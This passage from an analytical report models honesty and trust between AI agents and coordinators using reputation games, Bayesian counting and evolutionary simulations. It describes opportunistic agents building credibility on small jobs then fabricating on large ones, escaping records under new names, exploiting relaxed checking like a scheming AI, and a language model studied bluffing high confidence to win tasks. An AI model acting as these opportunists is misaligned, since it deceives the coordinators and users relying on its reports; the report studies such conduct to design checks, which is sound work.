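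They therefore look for agreements that survive such talks, meaning that the two sides never reach a point where both would rather switch to another part of the agreement. In their model, the truth comes out after each round. If renegotiation were impossible, sufficiently patient players could sustain full honesty, and the receiver could use the information as it liked. With renegotiation, the receiver can't get close to that outcome. The sender can still be truthful, but the receiver has to compromise on how it uses the truth. In the earlier budget example, where the agent wants 0.1 more than the job needs, the coordinator would learn the exact need and grant somewhat more. The more biased the sender is, the worse the receiver does.

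Software could make the harsher threat believable. If a coordinator's code permanently blocks any agent it catches, and neither the coordinator nor its operator can edit the block list, the parties cannot renegotiate the punishment.

### Last rounds and mutual disbelief

Suppose both sides know that their dealings end after round ten. In round ten the agent has no future dealings to protect, so it would fabricate its report if the coordinator believed it. The coordinator therefore doesn't believe it. In round nine the agent has no reason to protect its credibility either, because the coordinator will ignore its last report regardless. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. An uncertain end avoids this problem. If there is always a 95% chance of another round, the agent always has future dealings to protect.

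This argument assumes that a single round has only one equilibrium, but the budget example has two. In one, the agent says "small" or "large", and in the other, the coordinator ignores the agent. If the coordinator learns the true need after each round, it can get the agent to report its exact need in the first of two rounds by ignoring the agent in the second if the agent overstated its need. Overstating would gain the agent 0.010 in the first round, but the agent would lose 0.052 from being ignored in the second, so it stays honest as long as δ*d is above about 0.19.

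Mutual disbelief, which economists call *babbling*, is an equilibrium of every cheap-talk game, however patient the two sides are. When the coordinator can check reports, babbling remains an equilibrium only if good work is too rare to justify the checks. Meeting the honesty condition therefore makes lasting honesty possible, but doesn't guarantee that two agents will ever start to believe each other.

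### Building credibility and spending it

Unlike in the models discussed so far, the receiver in Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) doesn't know what the sender wants. Some senders share the receiver's interests and tell the truth. Others have opposed interests but can hide this by reporting accurately for a while. A sender becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information, and an opportunist can later use that credibility to deceive the receiver. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe the usual pattern in such models as early trust-building followed by exploitation, which destroys trust.

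Uncertainty of this kind also weakens the last-round argument. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) took games with a known end in which reputation plays no part, and showed that adding a small doubt about one player's payoffs makes reputation matter.

*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) works through a similar example with five rounds. In each round, a board hires one of two candidates. One is dependable and worth 0.5 to the board. The other is brilliant, and is worth 1 when well behaved and 0 otherwise. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the brilliant candidate will always behave well. If not, the candidate is an opportunist, who gains 2 from each round of employment and 1 more by misbehaving in that round. If there were only one round, the board would hire the dependable candidate.

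With five rounds, the board hires the brilliant candidate in each of the first four. An opportunist behaves well for three rounds, misbehaves with probability one half in the fourth and always misbehaves in the fifth. If the fourth round goes well, the board's estimate of the probability that the brilliant candidate is reliable rises to one half. The board is then indifferent between the two candidates and picks one at random for the fifth round. It expects to gain about 4.2 over the five rounds, compared with 2.5 from hiring the dependable candidate every time.

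A reliable candidate and an opportunist behave identically in the first three rounds, so the board's estimate of the chance that the candidate is reliable stays at one third despite a perfect record. In a longer game, a much smaller chance of reliability is enough to make an opportunist behave well in the early rounds. With these payoffs, an opportunist behaves well until the last ten rounds even if the board thinks that only one brilliant candidate in a thousand is reliable.

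If the stakes vary, an opportunist can gain by fabricating before the relationship ends. With *v* = 1, *d* = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, a fabrication loses an agent 4.5 in future credibility on average. The agent therefore stays honest on jobs where fabricating gains 3, but fabricates on a job where it gains 30. A coordinator takes a serious risk if it builds up trust in an agent on small jobs and then gives it a very large one.

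Gradual growth in the stakes can have the opposite effect. At δ = 0.8 and *d* = 0.5, an agent with *g* = 3 and *v* = 1 would fabricate. If both *g* and *v* grow by 10% each round, future rounds matter enough to keep the agent honest, but only if the growth continues indefinitely. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) reports a related result for the receiver's reputation. In its model, everyone knows the sender's interests, but the receiver may be biased and misuse what it learns. When the possible bias is large, both sides do best if the stakes start small and grow, because a biased receiver then has a reason to restrain itself early.

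*Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, by Benabou and Laroque, extends Sobel's model to advisers whose information is sometimes wrong. Because a false forecast may be an honest mistake, an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever being certain of it. Opportunistic AI agents are similarly hard to expose when they report on uncertain matters, such as whether a bug fix will hold.

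A sender's concern for its future credibility is also an imperfect substitute for a binding commitment to a reporting policy. Best and Quigley (2016), in *Persuasion for the Long-Run*, find that this concern can work as well as commitment only if the best policy to commit to is an honest one.

### How reputation can make an honest adviser lie

*Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) showed that concern for reputation can distort the advice of an adviser that has no conflict of interest. Suppose an agent advises a coordinator on whether a new supplier is better than the present one. Both answers are equally likely, and the agent's information is right 75% of the time. A *good* agent wants what the coordinator wants, while a *bad* agent always wants the coordinator to favour the new supplier. The coordinator considers the two types equally likely. It learns the truth after its decision, and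 then asks the same agent about a second, unrelated supplier.

A bad agent recommends new suppliers more often than a good one, so a recommendation to switch makes an agent look bad. If a bad agent always recommends switching and a good one is truthful, Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Advice | Truth | Coordinator's belief that the agent is good (50% at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | New supplier is better | 43% |
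| Switch | Present supplier is better | 20% |
| Don't switch | Either | 100% |

A correct recommendation to switch damages the agent's reputation, and a mistaken recommendation to stay improves it.

A good agent wants the coordinator to listen next time, so it has a reason to advise against a switch that it believes in. With these numbers, and if the two decisions matter equally to the bad agent, a good agent starts to lie once the second decision matters to it about twelve times as much as the first. That may sound like a lot, but the second decision can stand for a long series of later ones. (The comparison is rough, as Morris finds that a longer relationship has mixed effects.)

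When the future matters enough, no information passes in the first round. If good agents nearly always advise against switching, the coordinator learns little from that advice. The bad agent also stops recommending a switch, because doing so would badly damage its reputation and the coordinator wouldn't believe the recommendation.

In Morris's model, more concern for the future destroys honesty, because even a true report damages the sender if bad agents often say the same thing. The honesty condition, under which concern for the future supports honesty, assumes that only a false report can damage the sender.

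The effect depends on the coordinator knowing which way a bad agent is biased. In Sobel's model, the bad adviser wants the opposite of whatever is right, so telling the truth never looks suspicious, and a good adviser can always do so. Proof also helps, because the coordinator can hold an agent to the truth if the agent can later show what information it had. Evidence can therefore protect an honest agent from suspicion as well as protect the coordinator from fabrication.

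### Counting true and false reports

A receiver still has to turn a record into the probability *p*, and the simplest method is to count true and false reports. A *beta distribution* can represent the receiver's uncertainty about how often the sender's reports are true. The receiver can begin with Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and add 1 to the first parameter for each true report and 1 to the second for each false one. The estimated probability that the next report is true is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two. After 18 true reports and 2 false ones, the distribution is Beta(19, 3) and the estimate is 19/22, or about 0.864.

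With *b* = 10, *l* = 30 and *k* = 2, the coordinator relies on a report when *p* is above 0.933. A new agent starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.9375 after fourteen true reports in a row. If its fifteenth report is false, the estimate falls to 0.882, and the agent needs fourteen more true reports before the coordinator relies on it again. If a false report loses the coordinator 300 instead of 30, a new agent needs 149 true reports in a row.

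The coordinator should count only the reports it has confirmed to be true or false. Suppose 20% of an agent's reports are false and the coordinator discovers one in ten of those. If it counts all the other reports as true, its estimate of the agent's accuracy will approach 98%, when the real figure is 80%.

Since agents change, a receiver may want to give old reports less weight, but this limits how much it can trust any sender, however good the sender's record. If the coordinator shrinks its counts of past reports by 10% each round, its count of true reports never exceeds 10, so the estimate never exceeds 11/12, or 0.917. With the payoffs above, the coordinator would never stop checking.

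A receiver can also score each message's credibility and update its knowledge accordingly, as simulated agents do in *A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021). "Critical" agents give lower scores to messages that differ sharply from what they already believe. This catches crude lies, but it would also lead a receiver to discount surprising reports that are true.

Counting assumes that the sender's reliability doesn't depend on its record, but an opportunist can build a good record with fourteen true reports on small jobs and then fabricate a report on a large one. Keeping separate counts for small and large jobs would make this harder but would require more checks.

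### Reports about confidence

AI agents often report how confident they are, and a single failure can't prove such a report false. An agent that truthfully reports 90% confidence should still fail one time in ten. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models how reputation works when agents make such reports.

In each round, a user either pays an AI agent to try a task or does it herself, which costs more but always succeeds. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy or hard for it, and reports high or low confidence. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or whether its ability is high or low. A high-ability agent finds more tasks easy. An honest agent reports its true confidence, while a strategic agent reports whatever will earn it the most fees over time. The user finds out how well the agent does only if she delegates.

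Suppose success is worth 10 to the user, doing the task herself takes effort worth 6, and the agent's fee is 2. She should delegate if the agent's chance of success is above 0.6. Suppose that chance is 0.9 on easy tasks and 0.3 on hard ones, and 30% of tasks are easy. In the last round, strategic agents have no reputation to protect, so they always report high confidence. The user should then act on a report of high confidence only if she thinks the agent is at least 57% likely to be honest.

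Below that level, the user is in the region of *distrust* and never delegates. Above it, she is in the region of *conditional trust*, where she delegates after a high report but not after a low one. That region can include an area of *blind trust*, where she may delegate whatever the agent reports. Blind trust requires the agent to have a very good reputation for ability but a doubtful one for honesty, so that even a low report may well come from an agent with an easy task.

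Fully honest reporting is never an equilibrium in this model. If the user took every report to be honest, she would blame every failure on bad luck, so a strategic agent could claim high confidence on hard tasks without harming its reputation. In the honesty condition, *d* falls to zero once the receiver believes that everyone is honest.

Arghal and colleagues solve the game for two rounds, with the second standing for all later dealings. They ask when a strategic agent will *bluff*, meaning that it reports high confidence on a hard task. If the user delegates only after a high report, the answer depends on the agent's reputation:

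- A *robust* reputation survives a failure, so the agent always bluffs, however patient it is.
- A *fragile* reputation survives a success but not a failure. In the example, a bluff fails 70% of the time, so the agent always bluffs if this round's fee counts for more than 0.7 times the next one, and otherwise bluffs some of the time.
- An *exposed* reputation doesn't survive delegation on a high report, whatever the outcome. The agent always bluffs if this round's fee counts for more than the next one, and otherwise bluffs some of the time.

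Patience has less effect than the honesty condition would suggest. An agent with a fragile reputation can't stop bluffing completely, because the user would then see its failures as innocent again. Once the agent is patient enough not to bluff every time, more patience doesn't make it bluff less. How often it bluffs then depends only on the user's beliefs, and it bluffs more when she trusts it more.

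Strategic agents can also report low confidence on easy tasks, but only when the user treats a low-confidence report as at least as good a sign as a high-confidence one. She will do this only if she thinks most agents are strategic.

The researchers then put a language model in the agent's position and gave it its true chance of success, so that any misreporting came from incentives and not from poor self-knowledge. Across 100 combinations of beliefs and patience, the model claimed high confidence on 56% of hard tasks. Where the theory predicts that it should always bluff, it bluffed 72% of the time. It seems to have been too pessimistic about the user. In cases where she was certain to delegate after a high report, it put the chance at 68% on average.

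On real multiple-choice mathematics questions, the model overestimated its own accuracy by an average of about 10 percentage points when the researchers asked it directly and 19 points in the game. When it gave at least 90% confidence, it was correct 87% of the time outside the game and 74% of the time inside it.

Arghal and colleagues estimate that a user who took the model's reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent. If she knew how the model misreported, she could recover less than a third of that loss. She could not recover the rest, however sceptical she was, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs.

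Much of this also applies when the receiver is another agent. The "user" in the experiments was a Bayesian rule, which a coordinating agent could run itself. A coordinator that can either do a subtask itself or delegate it faces the same choice as that user, and it too sees the result only if it delegates.

However, the user in the model never delegates just to learn about the agent. A coordinator could set test tasks with known answers, which would expose bluffs sooner. The agent in the model also earns a fee for every task it wins, whatever the result. A subordinate agent in the same company may earn no such fee, and would then have a reason to bluff only if its training or instructions reward winning tasks.

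### Whether agents reach an equilibrium

All these models describe equilibria but leave open whether real agents reach one. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) proves that agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game if they have two abilities. They must learn about each other's strategies from past play by Bayesian updating, and their behaviour must gradually approach a best response to what they have learned, though they needn't choose the best action every time. The proof covers agents that repeatedly sample one plausible account of how a partner behaves and respond to it, which Kang considers a better description of language models than exact maximization.

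The proof also requires that the game go on indefinitely and that every agent see what the others do. Each agent's initial beliefs must contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some weight to the way the others actually behave. The basic version assumes that the agents know the payoffs, but an extension covers agents that have to learn them from their own noisy results.

The proof also excludes a class of adversarial games that includes rock-paper-scissors. The inspection game passes Kang's formal test, even though it has no equilibrium in pure strategies. A sender that always reports honestly gets 0, which is also the most it can guarantee itself against a receiver trying to minimize its payoff.

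For agents that think only one round ahead, Kang proves the weaker result that they approach an equilibrium of the single-round game. Such an agent would never give up an immediate gain to keep its credibility. Simulations with copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, were consistent with this distinction in five repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents that worked out their partner's strategy and planned ahead could sustain cooperation that depended on future rewards, but agents that looked one round ahead generally couldn't.

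The result gives only limited reassurance that agents will be honest. Mutual disbelief is also an equilibrium, and the proof doesn't establish which equilibrium agents will approach. Kang's agents also see every action, whereas a receiver often sees only the report and never learns whether it was true.

### Memory, copies and new names

According to Salonen and Wiberg, who take their list from Robert Wilson, reputation requires at least one player to have private information that persists, to expect to act several times, and to be unable to commit itself in advance. An AI agent may lack the continuity that reputation requires, because it may have no memory, run as many copies, or return under a different name.

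If receivers have no memory, a sender loses nothing when its fabrication is discovered. If they consult a sender's record in only half of all rounds, an agent caught fabricating loses half as much as it would if they always did. With *g* = 3, *v* = 1 and *d* = 0.5, this raises the lowest δ that keeps the agent honest from 0.857 to 0.923. Shared records, or accurate gossip between agents, can bring that threshold back down to 0.857.

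Forgetting earlier rounds can sometimes help. Morris considers a second decision-maker who can't see what happened in the first round. A good adviser then has no reason to distort its first piece of advice, but a bad adviser has no reason to restrain itself, and the second decision-maker can't tell which advisers are bad. Which effect is larger depends on how much the two decisions matter.

Something has to make the sender's behaviour respond to a loss of credibility, though the sender itself doesn't need a memory. A deployed model with fixed weights won't become more careful just because a coordinator has stopped believing it. Its δ is in effect zero unless it is instructed to consider future rounds (as in Arghal and colleagues' experiment), its operator changes the model after losing business, or training rewards lasting credibility.

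An operator may also replace the model behind a name, and the record then describes the old model. A coordinator that had seen fourteen true reports from the old model would rely on the new one without checking its reports. Restarting the count after each update is safer but requires more checks.

When an operator runs many copies of one agent, a shared reputation can make honesty much easier to sustain. For ten copies with *g* = 3, *v* = 1 and *d* = 0.1, the operator needs a δ of at least 0.968 to prefer honesty if receivers keep a separate record for each copy. If one discovery instead ends belief in all ten, a single fabrication puts ten times as much at risk. If all ten copies fabricate at once, the chance that at least one fabrication comes to light is 65%, and a δ of 0.822 is enough to deter the operator.

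This works only if the operator bears the loss for all ten copies and can control what they do. If each copy responds only to its own rewards, sharing a name weakens its incentive to be honest, because it can lose its credibility anyway when another copy fabricates a report.

An agent can escape its record by taking a new name. If receivers believe newcomers immediately, an agent caught fabricating loses almost nothing. Receivers can respond by ignoring newcomers for a while. With *g* = 3, *v* = 1, δ = 0.95 and *d* = 0.5, they must ignore them for eight rounds to deter fabrication, and every honest newcomer then gives up about 6.7 in credibility. With *d* = 0.1, no waiting period is long enough, because even permanent disbelief wouldn't deter an agent with that discount factor.

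A deposit that the operator forfeits if caught would be easier on honest newcomers, who would eventually get it back. With *g* = 3 and *d* = 0.5, a deposit of 6 is enough, provided both sides accept whoever holds the deposit and judges the evidence. Another option is to attach the record to a registered operator instead of the agent's name, because a company usually can't discard its identity as easily as software can.

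## Theory and simulation of whole populations of agents

In a market or a large company, many agents send and receive reports, and their operators tend to keep the set-ups that do well and replace the others. Agents may also pick up habits from one another, as coding agents have done with rule-breaking. A practice such as attaching test logs can therefore spread or die out even if no agent works out its best strategy. Evolutionary game theory studies this process, assuming only that strategies with higher payoffs become more common.

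### A small model of evidence and assertion

In this illustrative model with invented numbers, each sender either attaches evidence to its reports or merely asserts them. Acceptance is worth 1 to a sender, and preparing evidence uses up 0.1 of that. Each receiver either accepts every report unread or demands evidence. A receiver that demands evidence refuses bare assertions and loses 2 by reading whatever evidence it gets.

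Reports backed by evidence are always true, and a bare assertion is true with probability *p*. With *b* = 10 and *l* = 30 as before, the receiver gains *w* = *pb* − (1−*p*)*l* on average by accepting a bare assertion.

| | Receiver accepts everything | Receiver demands evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sender attaches evidence | sender 0.9, receiver 10 | sender 0.9, receiver 8 |
| Sender merely asserts | sender 1, receiver *w* | sender 0, receiver 0 |

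A sender that attaches evidence always earns 0.9. If a share *y* of receivers demand evidence, a sender that makes a claim without it earns 1 − *y* on average. Senders therefore do better by attaching evidence when more than a tenth of receivers demand it.

Demanding evidence helps a receiver only if the assertions it keeps out would have done harm on average, that is, only if *w* is negative. With these payoffs, *w* is negative when *p* is below 0.75.

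At *p* = 0.8, *w* is 2, and a receiver that accepts everything does better than one that demands evidence, whatever the senders do. Demands for evidence die out, so senders stop preparing it and make claims without evidence.

At *p* = 0.7, *w* is −2, and neither habit takes over. When most senders attach evidence, receivers waste effort by reading it, so fewer demand it. Once fewer than a tenth demand it, senders switch to making claims without evidence. Once fewer than half the senders attach evidence, receivers that demand it do better again, and their number grows until attaching evidence is worthwhile for senders.

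### Replicator dynamics

The usual equations for such changes are the *replicator dynamics*, in which a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff in its population. Suppose half the senders attach evidence and 30% of receivers demand it. Attaching evidence earns 0.9 and merely asserting earns 0.7, so the average is 0.8. Attaching evidence earns 0.1 more than the average, so its share grows at a rate of 10%, from 50% to about 55% after one unit of time.

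If *x* is the share of senders that attach evidence, the equations at *p* = 0.7 are

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*y* − 0.1)

d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − *y*)(2 − 4*x*).

The last bracket in each equation is the payoff advantage that senders get from attaching evidence, or receivers from demanding it. The factors *x*(1 − *x*) and *y*(1 − *y*) make change slow when nearly everyone does the same thing. Both brackets are zero when half the senders attach evidence and a tenth of the receivers demand it. From any other mix, the population circles around that point without settling on it, and the average shares over a full cycle equal the shares at that point.

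The swings can be large. If half the senders attach evidence and half the receivers demand it at the start, the share of receivers who demand it falls to about one in a thousand before recovering. In a population of a hundred receivers, probably none would still demand evidence at that low point, and the practice could return only if a receiver tried it anew.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) and *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) both have language models play games, then apply replicator dynamics to the measured payoffs to work out which types of agent would survive.

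### Why better accuracy can remove evidence

The table compares outcomes at three levels of accuracy with the outcome under a rule that requires 12% of receivers to demand evidence. The figures for *p* = 0.7 are averages over a cycle.

| | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.95 | Rule binding 12%, *p* = 0.7 or 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senders attaching evidence | 50% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Receivers demanding it | 10% | 0 | 0 | 12% |
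| Reports that are false but accepted | 13.5% | 20% | 5% | 0 |
| Receivers' average payoff | 4 | 2 | 8 | 9.76 |

When the accuracy of assertions sent without evidence rises from 70% to 80%, receivers accept more false reports and their payoff halves. At 70%, these assertions are unreliable enough that some receivers refuse them, which keeps half the senders attaching evidence. At 80%, accepting an assertion is worthwhile on average, so nobody refuses one and senders lose that reason to attach evidence. Accuracy has to reach 85% before receivers are as well off as they were at 70%.

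Each receiver that demands evidence uses 2 units to read it, but the resulting improvement in senders' behaviour benefits every receiver. Receivers therefore don't sustain the demand on their own, even though all of them would gain if they did.

A rule requiring more than a tenth of receivers to demand evidence solves this problem at either level of accuracy. Asserting without evidence then always earns less than 0.9, so every sender eventually attaches evidence. The other receivers accept everything unread, and can do so safely. The rule must stay in force, because without it receivers would stop demanding evidence and senders would stop providing it.

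A rule that binds slightly too few receivers can leave receivers worse off on average. At *p* = 0.8, if the rule binds 8% of receivers, senders still prefer to assert, and the bound receivers refuse every report they get. The receivers' average payoff then falls from 2 to 1.84.

### How far these outcomes depend on the payoffs

Bare assertions take over at *p* = 0.8 only if receivers cannot check them. If receivers can test any report themselves for the same 2, testing an assertion and using it only if it is true is worth 6, compared with 2 for accepting it untested. Behaviour then circles around a mix in which two thirds of senders attach evidence and half of receivers test reports. About 6.7% of reports are false, as in the inspection game. Evidence still disappears if assertions are accurate enough, but the threshold rises from 75% to 90%. Above 90%, asserting earns a sender more than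 0.9 even if every receiver tests, because more than nine in ten assertions pass.

The stakes matter in the same way. At *p* = 0.8, receivers that lose 50 from a false report, instead of 30, have a *w* of −2. If more than a tenth of receivers would lose this much, some evidence survives without any rule.

The rule's benefit depends on senders not knowing which receivers must follow it. If those receivers are visibly labeled, senders can give evidence only to them and make unsupported claims to everyone else.

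The model also assumes that nobody can forge evidence. Suppose forging a log lowers a sender's payoff by 0.02, and a receiver that reads the log detects the forgery half the time. Under the 12% rule, the sender's payoff is 0.92 for forging evidence, 0.90 for providing real evidence and 0.88 for making a claim without evidence, so forgery spreads. The rule would have to apply to more than 16% of receivers to prevent this.

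### Trust as reduced checking

Receivers in the small model follow a fixed habit with every sender, but Han, Perret and Powers, in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, study agents that check less as a partner's record improves. Pairs of agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each gains in the current round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent earns 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 2 and the cooperator loses 1. An agent also loses 0.25 each time it checks whether its partner cooperated.

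The model has five strategies:

- *Always cooperate* and *always defect* never check.
- *Tit-for-tat* checks every round and copies the partner's last move.
- The *truster* starts as tit-for-tat. Once its partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three, it cooperates and checks only a quarter of the time. If it catches a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat.
- The *exploiter* cooperates until the truster relaxes, and then defects.

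In a population of 100, agents tend to copy those with higher payoffs, and occasionally one tries a strategy at random. The researchers calculate the share of time the whole population spends on each strategy.

When pairs met for 50 rounds on average, trusting was the most common strategy as long as a check reduced the checker's payoff by no more than about 0.3. Above that, always defecting was the most common. Trusters replace tit-for-tat because, by the payoff formulas, two trusters earn about 0.93 each per round, while two tit-for-tat agents earn 0.75 each after the deduction for their checks. But an agent that always cooperates and never checks earns 1 among trusters, so it can spread, and defectors can then exploit it. As in the evidence model, agents that skip the checks benefit from the good behaviour that other agents' checks maintain.

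In a population of trusters that keep checking, the exploiter defects against each truster about four times on average before that truster notices. It earns 0.21 per round, while the trusters earn 0.93. If the trusters check only one round in fifty, the exploiter earns 1.27 and they earn 0.98. With these payoffs, exploiters can invade once trusters check less than about 3.5% of rounds.

Han, Perret and Powers find that trusters are most common at an intermediate checking rate. They also find that trust can reduce cooperation when checking takes little effort but trusters rarely do it, because agents that exploit trust then thrive where tit-for-tat would have kept them out.

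Trust also did poorly at very high stakes in short games. When the researchers multiplied the payoffs by 1,000 and pairs met for only 20 rounds on average, exploiters dominated, but trusters remained the most common in longer games. According to the payoff formulas, trusters outperform exploiters at these stakes only once they make up about 30% of the population if pairs meet for 20 rounds, or about 9% if they meet for 50. Multiplying the payoffs also enlarges the payoff differences that drive copying, so a few trusters are less likely to reach that threshold by chance. The result therefore reflects how the model represents copying as well as how agents treat important jobs.

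### Other games and honest mistakes

*The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) extended the model to two games in which cooperation is easier. In the *snowdrift* game, an agent does best to cooperate if its partner won't, while in the *stag hunt* it does best to cooperate if its partner will. The journal version is *Disentangling trust from cooperation*.

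Trusters were common in all three games, but they increased cooperation mainly where the temptation to defect was high. In the stag hunt, conditional strategies helped cooperation get started, and then agents that always cooperated took over because they lost no payoff to checking. Adding trusters made little difference to cooperation there, so how common trust is doesn't show how much it increases cooperation.

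The results changed when agents sometimes made mistakes, doing the opposite of what they intended. One accidental defection can set two tit-for-tat agents retaliating against each other. If each makes a mistake in 2% of rounds, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 rounds is about 87%. A truster overlooks mistakes in the rounds it doesn't check. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, adding the trust-based strategies increased cooperation most when the error rate was 2–3%. With errors, these strategies also increased cooperation in the stag hunt. But mistakes made trusters less common and defectors more common.

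Reducing the checking rate from 25% to 4% increased cooperation in the snowdrift and stag hunt games but decreased it in the Prisoner's Dilemma. These simulations therefore don't give a coordinator a single best rate, because the right rate depends on how much its partners could gain by misreporting.

The payoffs are also part of why overlooking mistakes helps. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a truster that misses a defection loses 1, as much as it gains from a round of cooperation. If a coordinator loses 30 from a false report and gains 10 from a true one, each overlooked mistake does much more damage.

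In both studies, the strategies have fixed thresholds and checking rates, so a truster can't become more careful as exploiters spread. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* also notes that agents in the model never regain lost trust. The paper compares the exploiter to a scheming AI system that behaves well until its developer relaxes oversight, and suggests recalibrating the payoffs with data from experiments on controlling such systems.

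### Trust under a penalty

No published model appears to combine the three elements needed to cover this report's whole subject: changing trust, outside rules and a norm of giving evidence. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with the first two. In its model, developers release safe or unsafe AI systems, and users decide whether to adopt them and how often to check. Safety adds *c* to a developer's expenses, and an institution imposes a penalty *v* on unsafe developers.

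There are five types of user. One always adopts, one never does, and a third checks every round and adopts only if the last outcome was good. The other two start by checking every round, but one checks less after a run of good outcomes and the other after a run of bad ones.

The researchers analysed the model with replicator dynamics, with copying in finite populations and with reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from their own rewards. They found three lasting outcomes: users reject unsafe systems, adopt unsafe systems widely, or adopt safe systems widely. The last occurs when the penalty exceeds the extra expense of safety and users can still afford to check at least occasionally.

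Suppose adoption is worth 4 to a developer, safety costs it 1, and there are ten rounds and no penalty. If users check every round, a safe developer earns 3 per round, while an unsafe one loses its users after the first round and averages 0.4. Checks alone are enough to make safety worthwhile. But once every developer is safe, users who never check do best. When they take over, an unsafe developer earns 4 and a safe one 3, so only a penalty above 1 stops developers from becoming unsafe.

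However, the penalty can't create a market when nobody adopts the systems, because a safe developer still pays for safety and an unsafe one loses nothing. Safe developers can get some business from users who are willing to try a system and check it.

In this model, an unsafe developer incurs the full penalty whenever a user adopts its system, even if the user never checks it. The model therefore assumes, in effect, an institution that always detects unsafe systems. If the institution detected only one in five, the penalty would have to be more than five times the expense of safety to deter unsafe development.

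Developers also can't prove that their systems are safe. If they could, a user might rely on evidence instead of a track record, and a newcomer could earn trust quickly. The small model above includes evidence and a rule, but its receivers don't learn about individual senders. A joint model would need both evidence and learning about individual senders, since a receiver that trusts a sender with a good record may stop reading its evidence.

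### Adding honest agents or adding investigators

An operator that wants more honesty in a population could add committed agents that always tell the truth, or ones that always investigate. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) simulated both policies with 900 agents on different networks. The ordinary agents could be deceivers, truth-tellers that never check, or investigators that tell the truth and give up some payoff to verify what others say. They tended to copy partners with higher payoffs, while the committed agents never changed strategy.

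Without committed agents, behaviour cycled. Deceivers did better than truth-tellers, investigators did better than deceivers, and truth-tellers did better than investigators because verification reduced the investigators' payoffs.

Committed truth-tellers increased deception among the other agents, because they gave deceivers more partners to exploit. Committed investigators increased truth-telling. The table gives the share of committed agents at which each effect was strongest. For scale-free networks, in which a few agents have very many links, it gives the peak at low numbers of committed agents.

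| Network | Committed truth-tellers | Deceivers among the others | Committed investigators | Truth-tellers among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 13% | 85% | 29% | 66% |
| Scale-free | 2% | 89% | 1% | 74% |
| Everyone linked | 30% | 70% | 20% | 80% |

The small model of evidence has the same asymmetry. At *p* = 0.7, if 40% of senders always attach evidence, receivers have less reason to demand it, and on average only a sixth of the other senders attach any. If more than half always attach it, the others all stop. But if more than a tenth of receivers always demand evidence, every sender eventually provides it.

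The strength of the effect in scale-free networks may depend on how the model combines payoffs. Each agent's score is its total over all partners, so a well-connected agent can score much higher than its neighbours, which makes them likely to copy it. Averaging over partners would remove the advantage of having more of them.

Song and colleagues also report that penalties for exposed deceivers don't end the cycles but do shift the population towards deceivers and investigators. This shift comes from an odd feature of the payoff formula, which multiplies a deceiver's loss from meeting an investigator by one minus the penalty. At the settings used, the loss is 0.15 without a penalty, and a penalty of 0.8 reduces it to 0.03.

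In a population where everyone meets everyone, the payoffs imply average shares of 50% deceivers, 30% truth-tellers and 20% investigators without the penalty. With a "penalty" of 0.8, the shares become 66%, 8% and 26%. A real penalty that doubled the deceiver's loss to 0.30 would instead give 38% deceivers, 46% truth-tellers and 15% investigators, although the cycles would continue.

Payoffs in this model also measure how much better an agent does than its partner, so two truth-tellers gain nothing from dealing with each other. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which deception was stable only when agents cared about doing better than others. *When Less is More* (2025) also assumes opposed interests, since its senders report a coin toss and gain only if the receiver guesses wrong. Neither assumption fits a coding agent and a coordinator that both benefit when a true report leads to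 a finished job.

### A reputation system in a simulated market

Some researchers design rules that give honest agents an advantage, then test those rules in simulation. *Ev-Trust* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes such rules for a market in which agents buy services from one another without a central authority. A provider can deliver high-quality work, deliver low-quality work, commit fraud or refuse the job. Buyers choose the provider they trust most and pay more if their trust in it is above a threshold. Providers also rate buyers and can turn away those they distrust.

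A buyer's trust in a provider combines the buyer's own experience with the opinions of agents it trusts. After each job, the system measures how closely the reply matches the request in meaning and how far it departs from the provider's usual replies. A reply that breaks an explicit requirement gets no credit for matching. The system then updates the buyer's trust using Bayes' rule.

The theory uses replicator dynamics for the shares of honest providers and honest buyers. A population in which everyone is honest resists a small number of dishonest newcomers if honest buyers do better than dishonest ones and

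α > (*c*<sub>h</sub> − δ)/(*r*<sub>H</sub> ΔΨ).

Here α is the weight a provider gives to future business, *c*<sub>h</sub> is the cost of good work, *r*<sub>H</sub> is the higher payment, and δ is the penalty risk of fraud, not the discount factor. ΔΨ is how much more likely buyers are to choose a trusted provider than a distrusted one.

In one of the paper's sample transactions, good work costs 5 and the payment is 15. If δ is 1 and trusted providers are 40 percentage points more likely to get the job, α must exceed 0.67. If noise in the trust scores reduces that difference to 10 points, α must exceed 2.67. The honesty condition for a single sender has the same form.

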